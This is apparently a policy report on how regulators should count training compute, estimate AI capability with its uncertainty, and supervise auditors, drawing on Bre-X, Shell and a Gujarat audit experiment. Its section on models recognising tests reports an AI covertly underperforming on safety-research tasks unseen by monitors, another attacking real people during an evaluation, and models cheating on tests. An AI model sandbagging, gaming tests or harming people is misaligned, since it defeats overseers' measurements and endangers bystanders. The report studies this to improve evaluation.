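Some allowance is unavoidable because the guidelines ask developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, including after release. The European Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. If the developer in the example released its model at 8.8 × 10²⁵ and then spent another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ after all.

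### Exclusions that developers could exploit

Each exclusion gives developers a reason to move work into the excluded category. Under the European Commission's rules, the developer in the example could publish its synthetic data and subtract 2 × 10²⁵ from its total. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The drawback of using this loophole is that competitors would get the data too.

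Distillation is a cheaper way around the threshold. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a teacher that it never releases and 3 × 10²⁵ to train the student. Training both takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold if the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total.

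The exclusion for discarded branches depends on what the developer discarded, since a company might abandon a branch but keep its data or some of its parameters. The European Commission requires developers to count the training behind any existing parameters they build into a new model. An auditor could check for reuse by looking at which files the final training run loaded.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in their rules. When a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models, the rules would count only the existing model that took the most compute to train. A model built from ten models that took 10²⁵ operations each would count as 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues had seen no evidence of developers hiding compute this way and would tighten the rule if they found any.

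### The case for a narrower count

Counting everything would close these loopholes but create other problems. A developer may keep the best of ten generated answers or the best of a hundred, so the same training example can take very different amounts of compute. The European Commission deals with this by counting the rejected answers too. That works when the developer generated the data itself but is much harder when the data came from elsewhere. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed the compute involved. If developers counted only the data they generated themselves, a company that bought the same data would report a lower total than the one that generated it, even if their models were equally capable.

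Many models can also train on the same synthetic data, which makes it unclear which model's total should include the compute used to generate it. It is similarly unclear where to count discarded branches, because what staff learn from a failed experiment may improve every later model. Erben and colleagues compare this to developers building on earlier research. They also worry that broad counting would discourage useful techniques. Merging two separately trained models can double the compute count without doubling the merged model's capabilities.

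The definition still counts any computation that updates the final model or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why producing training material should count. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models also involves generating many attempts, and a definition that excluded them could leave out much of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the example.

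The AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute, which largely settles the question under EU law. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the exclusion they prefer. They also advise against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because such training often also makes it more capable.

A regulator that doesn't want to choose a single definition could require developers to report each component separately. The example would then appear as 4.8, 2, 2 and 2 × 10²⁵ rather than as one total. The regulator could calculate the total under any of the rules and would notice if a company's discarded branches suddenly tripled. The law would still need one definition for its threshold, but the regulator would also see the work that definition excludes.

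### Whether compute still indicates capability

A precise count of training compute is of limited use if it no longer helps predict what a model can do. In a 2025 essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that changes in training had weakened the link between compute and capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and increasing pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a better model. Later methods get more capability from each operation, or use compute that the usual totals leave out.

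Training a model to reason through problems is the clearest example of how the same amount of compute can have very different effects on capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Adding 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to 4.8 × 10²⁵ of pre-training therefore treats the two kinds of operation as equivalent when their effects are very different.

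Distillation further weakens the connection between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The European Commission also excludes the compute used to train separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. After release, tools such as web search and coding software can improve results without more training. Epoch AI doubts that lowering the compute thresholds would be enough to solve these problems, because nobody knows how much each method contributes or how the methods interact.

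Using more compute each time someone runs a model can also make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds do not count this "inference" compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that regulators could count it as well. But customers determine much of it after release, so a developer could not give a final figure in advance. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of thresholds aimed at developers, except where it is part of training.

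The main defence of thresholds is that compute, though a poor measure of danger, can serve as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use it only for this purpose. Crossing a threshold would lead to notification and closer examination, which would determine the appropriate safeguards. Later work has mostly kept this argument but narrowed it. *Beyond Training* still considers compute useful for identifying models at the training stage, but not for governing them afterwards. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

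Erben and colleagues want the filter to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Because the existing EU threshold could cover hundreds of models by 2026, they recommended raising it to 10²⁶. They also recommended reviewing it twice a year, and considered setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run instead. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations in training, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵, which he said could burden smaller developers. If his figure is right, a tenth of the largest run would also be about 10²⁶.

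A threshold that rises with the size of the largest training runs keeps the number of covered models manageable, but as training becomes more efficient, it exempts models as capable as those it used to cover. This is acceptable only if regulators have another way to reach a dangerous model. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses such a risk with evidence such as benchmark results, but the Commission will not accept the developer's safeguards as a reason to exempt the model. California's law identifies frontier models by compute alone, so mistakes in the count matter more there.

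Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance instead, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. This would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold missed. But developers can estimate compute before training begins, and they can't test performance until the model exists. Performance can also serve as a check on reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do unusually well for their declared compute. As training methods diverge, that check becomes harder to interpret, because a surprisingly good model may have under-reported compute or may have been distilled from a stronger model.

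## Reporting a capability estimate with its uncertainty

A capability estimate comes from a sample of tasks, so a regulator that relies on it needs to know how the developer produced it and how wrong it could be.

### From test tasks to one number

Producing a capability score takes four steps. The developer chooses tasks, such as exam questions, software bugs or simulated computer networks to break into. It gets the model's best performance by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time and computing power. It scores the results using an answer key, a program that runs the model's code, human graders or another AI model. Finally, it combines the scores from many benchmarks into an index.

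The last step usually relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, AI models take the place of the students. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Two benchmarks, the coding test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level well and tells a regulator little about much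 weaker or stronger ones.

Epoch AI infers C, D and α by finding the values that fit all the scores at once. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if enough other models link the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for known errors in the benchmarks. The error rate can be high, and was 43% on the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark across settings, and drops models with fewer than four scores.

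The formula doesn't fix the scale. If Epoch AI added ten points to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the resulting scale to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. Five points at 130 need not be the same gain in ability as five points at 160. A model's score can also change without any change to the model, when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits the index. A law that sets a limit in index points would have to name the version of the index.

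A single number also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges this and uses one number for simplicity. That number predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might prefer an index built only from hacking tests, though it would use fewer benchmarks and so have a wider margin of error.

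### Why Anthropic's index is on a different scale

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The fit uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warned that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, because only a few models and tests connect the internal and public data. A small error in those connecting results could shift or stretch the scores of all Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's.

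A capability estimate also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general score would suggest, and that many did worse at mathematics. An index with many coding tests would overstate Claude's general capability. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, acknowledged that this is a form of selection, and called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic's index also counts a model with and without written reasoning as two models, while Epoch AI's combines the best results from both.

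An AECI of 160 and an ECI of 160 could therefore describe models of quite different ability. *Messier* (2026), which built a scale from test results for AI agents, avoided this problem by comparing only its ranking of models with the ECI's, not the absolute values. Regulators can't do that if they need to know whether a model is above a fixed limit. They would need either every developer to run a common set of tests large enough to link the scales, or one organisation to calculate the index for everyone.

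Growth rates are easier to compare than levels. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, a ratio that still depends on the benchmarks but not on where the scale starts or how large its units are.

### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error comes from luck, and more testing reduces it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting any question right. On a test of 200 independent questions, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points. On 800 questions, it is about 1.8 points. Repeating the same test helps less than adding questions, because it averages out luck in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

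Bias pushes the result in the same direction however often the tester repeats the test. Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks, once obtained a mean score of 55%, with a margin of 3 points, that differed from other published scores. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because testers often don't report the instructions they gave the model or how much randomness they allowed in its answers.

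Many researchers don't even report sampling error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Anthropic publishes error bars for the AECI. It refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range shows how much a score depends on which of the company's benchmarks are included. However, any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. If the score were a simple average, the error bars would be about half as wide as an ordinary confidence interval. The effect on a fitted index is probably similar, but an auditor should check it. Refitting also can't show how a score would change if the index included a kind of test the company doesn't have.

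Four problems can distort the score itself, and they don't all push it in the same direction. The first three follow here.

Weak elicitation makes a capability score too low. An outside partner gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. Anthropic described the outside results as a lower bound because time limits restricted how many experiments the model could run. The testers also saw poor judgement and overconfident conclusions, so more time might not have been enough to find the fifth insight. A regulator who received only the score could not tell whether the time limits or the model's poor judgement explained the missing insight.

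Saturation, in which the best models all score close to the maximum, mostly makes the estimate less precise. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score implies a large change in capability. On ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 52% increases the estimate by about 0.4 points, while a rise from 97% to 99% increases it by about 5. A few wrongly marked questions could account for the second increase. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which is why its AECI had large error bars. Newer, harder tests help only gradually. As Ho and colleagues noted, few models do well on them at first, so their estimated difficulty is uncertain and probably too high.

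Test questions in the training data make the score too high, because the model may have memorized answers it could not have worked out. An auditor can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. A regulator may mind this error less than weak elicitation, since inflated scores make a model look more dangerous than it is. But the error can also make progress look smaller than it was, if last year's model was trained on the questions and this year's was not.

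### Models that recognise a test

A model can react to being measured, and such reactions may be getting harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Testers can no longer assume that a model is unaware of being tested, though a model that considers the possibility may still behave as it otherwise would. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI reported more signs of recognising evaluations in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

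There is evidence that a model's performance can depend on a task's apparent purpose. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capability research. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capability framing. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and suspects that the model finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

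The motive makes little difference to the measurement. A tester who used only the safety framing would have missed more than a third of what the model did under the other framing. Under the ECI formula, a drop in score from 16% to 10% lowers the capability estimate by about 3 points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 7 points on one with WeirdML's slope.

A model can also behave worse because it recognises a test or wrongly believes it is in one. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in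 a simulation. Models may also cheat on a test, which raises their scores. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.

Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for test recognition. They can describe matched tasks in different ways, as OpenAI did, and report the results separately. They can also compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. This comparison is weaker because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

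### Comparing the estimate with a limit

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model above 160 on a named index. A developer reports an estimate of 155 with a standard error of 5, so the limit is one standard error above the estimate. If the estimate is unbiased and its errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 16% chance that the model is over the limit.

A regulator who wants that chance below 5% needs the limit to lie at least 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

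160 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 151.8.

The developer would therefore need an estimate under about 151.8 to avoid the extra safeguards, and 155 is too high.

Engineers call the gap between the legal limit and the stricter working limit a guard band. If a metal shaft may be at most 10 millimetres wide and the gauge has a standard error of 0.01 millimetres, a factory might accept only shafts that measure less than 9.98 millimetres. For the capability estimate, the guard band is 8.2 points wide.

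This calculation is wrong if the estimate is biased. Suppose weak elicitation lowered the estimate by 4 points, which is within the range implied by the GPT-6 Astra result. The best estimate of the model's capability is then 159, and the chance that it is over the limit is about 42%.

| Standard error | Points hidden by weak elicitation | Chance of being over 160 if the reported estimate is 155 | Highest estimate that keeps the chance below 5% |
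|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16% | 151.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 42% | 147.8 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2% | 155.9 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 34% | 151.9 |

A developer that tested four times as much might halve its standard error. If the regulator assumed there was no bias, the chance of being over the limit would appear to fall from 16% to 2%, and the developer would avoid the safeguards even though its estimate was still 155. If weak elicitation still lowered the estimate by 4 points, the real chance would be 34%. A guard band based only on sampling error therefore rewards developers for repeating a weak test instead of improving it.

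Measurement laboratories correct for bias before they set a guard band, for example by checking a scale against a certified weight. Testers have no AI model with a certified capability to check against. The nearest substitute is experience with earlier models, such as how much their scores rose when outside teams worked on them. If that experience suggested a correction of 4 points with a standard error of 3, the combined standard error would be √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, and the working limit would fall to about 146.4.

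The regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If estimates have a standard error of 5 and no bias, a developer that has to show its model is under the limit needs an estimate below 151.8, while a regulator that has to show the model is over the limit needs one above 168.2. Between those values, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden. That 16-point range is very roughly a year's improvement in the best models at the pace Ho and colleagues measured up to 2025.

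Even if the tests are unbiased, it is disputable whether the estimate is centred on the truth. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which calculates a price index for AI services, moves each capability estimate towards the typical capability of models that entered the market around the same time, and moves the least precise estimates furthest. If comparable models average 150 and their true capabilities have a standard deviation of 5, the same method would lower the estimate from 155 to 152.5 and cut the chance of being over the limit from 16% to less than 2%, without any new tests.

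This adjustment is reasonable for a price index covering many models. It is riskier for a safety limit, because regulators worry most about a model that is unlike its contemporaries. A developer could also pick a weak comparison group. If the rules allow the adjustment at all, they should specify the group in advance.

### What an auditor needs to reproduce the figure

An auditor who receives only "155, standard error 5" can't check the estimate. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way to report the context of an AI evaluation. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, it includes the reasons for the choices made, the assumptions, and the limitations.

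Staufer and colleagues compared 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 with this template, scoring each item from 0 to 2. The reports did fairly well on what they evaluated, averaging 1.25, but averaged 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid. None of the reports included an explanation of what would make its results out of date.

A capability index needs more technical detail than the card requires. Combining the card with the problems described above, a report should state:

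- the exact version of the model, its settings and whether its safeguards were on
- the version of each benchmark, and any questions that the developer left out or knows the model saw in training
- the instructions, tools, time, computing power and number of attempts for each task
- the scoring rules, including how the graders treated refusals and cheating
- every score that went into the index, with the number of runs
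- the formula, the models that fix the scale, the date of the data and the code for the fit
- the method behind the standard error, and any allowance for bias
- who ran the tests, who paid them, what access they had and for how long
- the date or event after which the estimate expires.

Current reports fall short even on basic items. Anthropic published its AECI scores only as a chart, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The model version matters because developers keep changing a model before release. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

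In their work on audit cards, Staufer and colleagues did not cover the hardest technical part, elicitation techniques and the choice of specific metrics. They refer readers to the separate literature on each kind of test. An auditor could therefore receive a complete card, repeat every step, get 155 again and miss the same 4 points as the developer. To find those points, the auditor would have to try to get more out of the model with methods the developer didn't choose.

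The card also doesn't establish that its contents are true. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. They suggest redacting sensitive details but otherwise leave open who should see the card. This is a practical problem for an index like the AECI. If Anthropic published its internal benchmarks so that anyone could reproduce the score, the questions could end up in later models' training data, and the tests would lose their value. If it keeps them secret, only people it gives access to can repeat the measurement.

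## Choosing, paying and supervising the certifier

A regulator that cannot repeat a measurement has to trust whoever certified it. That trust is reasonable if the certifier understands the subject, can refuse to sign without losing business, risks something personally by signing carelessly, and answers to a body that can take away the right to sign. The mining and oil industries have rules on all four points, and wrote several of those rules after expensive failures.

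### Who may sign for a reserve

A Canadian or Australian mining company can publish a resource estimate only if a named individual takes responsibility for it. Canada's NI 43-101 calls this individual a "qualified person" and Australia's JORC Code a "competent person". Both require at least five years' relevant experience and membership of a professional body that can discipline its members. Under JORC's 2012 edition, the experience must match both the type of deposit and the task, so a geologist who has worked only on coal cannot sign a gold estimate. A company's own employee can sign for routine announcements, but Canada generally requires an independent person when a company first reports a resource on an important property.

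The company also needs the signer's written consent to the way it presents the findings, which stops it from quoting one favourable sentence from a cautious report. Consent can also make the signer liable. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an expert who agreed to be named in the document that registers new shares for sale if the expert's part of it was materially false. The expert can defend against the claim by showing a reasonable investigation and an honest belief in the result.

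Oil companies use two kinds of outside expert. An evaluator produces an estimate from the raw data, while an auditor reviews someone else's estimate. Under SPE's standards, an auditor should have ten years' practical experience, including at least five in charge of estimating reserves. Under the SEC's definition in the eCFR, the auditor reviews "certain of the pertinent facts" and gives an opinion on the methods, the data, the thoroughness of the work and the classification, and on whether the quantities are reasonable.

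SPE's standards treat a quantity as reasonable if the auditor's own figure differs from it by no more than 10%. The auditor can apply this tolerance to the company's total. Suppose a company reports 100 million barrels for each of ten fields, and the auditor agrees about nine of them but thinks the tenth holds only 20 million. The totals are 1,000 million and 920 million, so the auditor can sign, even though the company's figure for the tenth field is five times the auditor's.

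A 10% tolerance would work badly for AI. An auditor who counted 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations could accept a developer's figure of 9.5 × 10²⁵, although only the auditor's count is over the American threshold. On a capability index, 10% of 155 is 15.5 points, or roughly a year's progress. A percentage of an index like the ECI is also arbitrary, because the index has no natural zero. Stating the index tolerance in points, and tightening the tolerance for any figure close to a legal limit, would make more sense.

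The experience rules need adapting as well. Requiring ten years' experience of frontier models would exclude almost everyone, since the field is hardly older than that. JORC's idea of matching the signer to the task is more useful. An engineer who understands computing clusters could sign for training compute, and someone with a record of testing models for hacking ability could sign for the results of that test. Neither would have to vouch for the other's figure.

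### Bre-X and the crushed core

Bre-X Minerals, a small Calgary company, said it had found one of the largest gold deposits in history at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo, but there was no gold worth mining. By February 1997 the company put the deposit at 71 million ounces. At its peak, the stock market valued Bre-X at $6 billion (Maclean's, *Bre-X Collapses*, 1997).

Explorers drill out cylinders of rock called core. They normally split each cylinder lengthwise, send half to a laboratory and keep the other half so someone else can check the result. Bre-X crushed the whole core, saying that splitting it would lose too much gold. It sent the samples in bags downriver to a warehouse in Samarinda and often kept them there for weeks or months before trucking them to the laboratory. Someone added gold from another source along the way, probably in Samarinda.

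Several reputable firms then worked on the samples or the data without noticing:

- Indo Assay, the laboratory, measured the gold in the bags accurately. Its job did not include asking how the gold got there.
- Kilborn, an engineering firm, calculated the size of the deposit from Bre-X's own numbers. Bre-X's presentations led investors to think that Kilborn was independently auditing the results.
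- MRDI, a respected firm of mineral auditors, reviewed the project in late 1996 with a team that included an expert on sampling coarse gold. It judged Bre-X's work to be "of a high industry standard", according to The Northern Miner's *Busang criticisms led to distortion*.

The fraud came to light when other companies did their own sampling. Barrick, a rival mining company, tested small leftover pieces of core in December 1996 and found little gold, but had to leave the site before it could drill. Freeport-McMoRan, which had agreed to become a partner, drilled seven holes in early 1997 and found none. Bre-X then hired a consultancy, Strathcona, to settle the matter. The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X* describes how Strathcona drilled six holes beside Bre-X's, guarded the samples and sent them to three laboratories. The richest sample contained 0.3 grams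 of gold per tonne, while Bre-X had claimed an average of 2.5. In its report that May, quoted in CNNfn's *No gold at Bre-X site* (1997), Strathcona called the scale and precision of the tampering "without precedent".

Bre-X paid both Kilborn and Strathcona, so who paid them cannot fully explain why their findings differed. Strathcona had its own samples and a direct question to answer, and Freeport's results had already made a favourable report risky.

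In 2007 a Canadian judge acquitted Bre-X's vice-president, John Felderhof, of insider trading and misleading disclosure. According to a commentary in The Northern Miner, the judge relied heavily on the fact that many reputable professionals had handled the samples and data without raising concerns. The commentary casts doubt on whether all of them did an adequate job, noting that Kilborn copied Bre-X's numbers into its spreadsheets without verifying them. An expert who signs without checking can therefore mislead investors and give the company's executives a legal defence.

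Canada's securities regulators responded with NI 43-101, which took effect in 2001. A company's technical report must name a qualified person, who normally has to visit the site, and explain how that person verified the data. A consultant retained by Felderhof's lawyers argued in The Northern Miner that no such rule can stop a determined and well-planned fraud. He was probably right about rules that only require credentials, since MRDI's reviewers would have met them easily, but independent drilling exposed Busang within weeks.

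An AI auditor who recalculates a capability index from the developer's own scores is doing what Kilborn did. Running new tests is closer to drilling a second hole, provided the auditor can establish that the model under test is the one the company uses. The developer also has to keep the transcripts of its original tests, because an auditor cannot recheck the final scores without them, just as investigators could not recheck the crushed core.

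### Shell's part-time auditor

Shell's internal audit failed because the auditor had little power and worked for the people he was auditing. Between January and May 2004, Shell removed 4.47 billion barrels, or 23%, from the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004).

A retired Shell engineer checked those reserves, working part-time and without staff. He briefly visited a handful of operating units each year and reached each one only once every four years or more. He had plenty of experience with oil reservoirs but little training in the SEC's rules. He reported to the managers of the exploration and production division, whose figures he was auditing. From January 1999 until September 2003, he did not rate a single unit "unsatisfactory".

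In early 2000 he warned that Shell's Nigerian reserves depended on large future increases in production, and he repeated the warning in his next two annual reports. Management left the figures in place, and he had no authority to make anyone change them. The SEC found that at other times he helped keep doubtful reserves on the books by advising local managers to submit development plans they were unlikely ever to carry out, solely to support their figures.

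Shell left a bad figure for the Gorgon gas field off Australia uncorrected for years. In 1997 it counted gas equivalent to more than 550 million barrels of oil there as proved, without a sales contract or a decision to develop the field. It later learned that none of its partners had counted any. Its own staff were calling the entry "dodgy" by December 2002, but Shell did not remove it until 2004.

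Shell's audit committee hired the law firm Davis Polk to investigate. In the summary published with Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004), the auditor says he should have been more forceful about conflicts with the SEC's rules, but that it "would probably have cost me my job in those days". Reserves also counted towards Shell's pay scorecards. Davis Polk recommended removing reserves from the scorecards regardless of the sums involved, because staff believed they were an important influence on behaviour.

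Shell's financial auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers and KPMG, did not make up for the weak internal check. Fabian reports that both firms kept issuing clean opinions although, according to an investor lawsuit, they had received memos about problems with the reserves.

Shell moved its reserves auditor into the group's internal audit department, with direct access to the board's audit committee. It also brought in outside experts and began auditing every major unit each year. The rules the SEC adopted at the end of 2008 were milder. A company must describe its internal controls and state the qualifications of the person in charge of its estimates. If it says that outsiders audited its reserves, it must file their signed report, including the methods they used and the proportion of the reserves they covered. But a company can still report without any outside audit. Fabian says investors asked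 for outside audits to be required after the scandals at Shell, El Paso and Repsol YPF, and oil companies fought the proposal.

Frontier developers have internal assessors too, and a regulator could ask whom those assessors report to. Assessors who report to the executive in charge of releasing models are in much the same position as Shell's auditor. The filing could also state whether anyone's bonus depends on the reported figure.

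### The experiment in Gujarat

These two cases show what can go wrong but not the effect of better rules, which a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured directly. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories hired their environmental auditors.

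Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

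The sample consisted of 473 plants, and the researchers put roughly half of them into a new system at random. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit such plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
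- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The figures for airborne particles show what those auditors had been doing:

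| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, but back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors seem to have preferred to report readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, because a narrow pass attracted less attention than an excellent result.

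Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better auditors choosing the better-paid work can't explain the result.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator closed plants or cut off their electricity mainly when they exceeded the limits by a wide margin, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its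 direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. If auditors are assigned at random but there are no back-checks, the plant and the auditor can agree on a bribe.

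### A market with few buyers and few auditors

Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more organisations able to examine them, so each part of the package would work differently.

A lottery would achieve little. With five developers and three auditors, everyone could guess who might audit whom, and conflicts of interest might leave only one candidate. Random assignment was valuable because plants could neither pick nor dismiss their auditor. A regulator can keep that benefit by choosing the auditor itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it certainly would with a frontier developer. The drawback of longer assignments is that auditors and staff get to know each other better.

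Payment from a common pool transfers more easily, but a voluntary pool would be fragile. If five developers contributed equally, any one could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Contributions would have to be compulsory and set by a formula that a developer could not renegotiate after a bad report.

Random back-checks are good at detecting frequent false passes but can easily miss a single one. Suppose auditors certify 100 figures a year and falsely pass 29 of them, the rate found in Gujarat. If a second team rechecks 20 figures chosen at random, it is almost certain to find at least one false pass. But if only one figure is false, and it keeps a dangerous model below a legal limit, the chance of finding it is just 20%. An AI regulator would therefore do better to recheck every figure near a threshold and sample the rest. It also couldn't rely on finding a suspicious cluster just below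 the limit, because a few developers don't produce enough figures for a cluster to show.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams testing the same AI model may get different scores because one was better at bringing out what the model can do. If pay depended on agreement, auditors would have a reason to use the standard method and stop looking for hidden ability. A fairer rule would penalise an auditor when a second team with similar time and access found much more capability, but never when it found less. For training compute, where both teams count from the same records, pay could depend on agreement, as it did in Gujarat.

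In a small market, reputation matters more to each auditor, which might partly make up for the lack of competition. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but are sceptical of relying on it, noting that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

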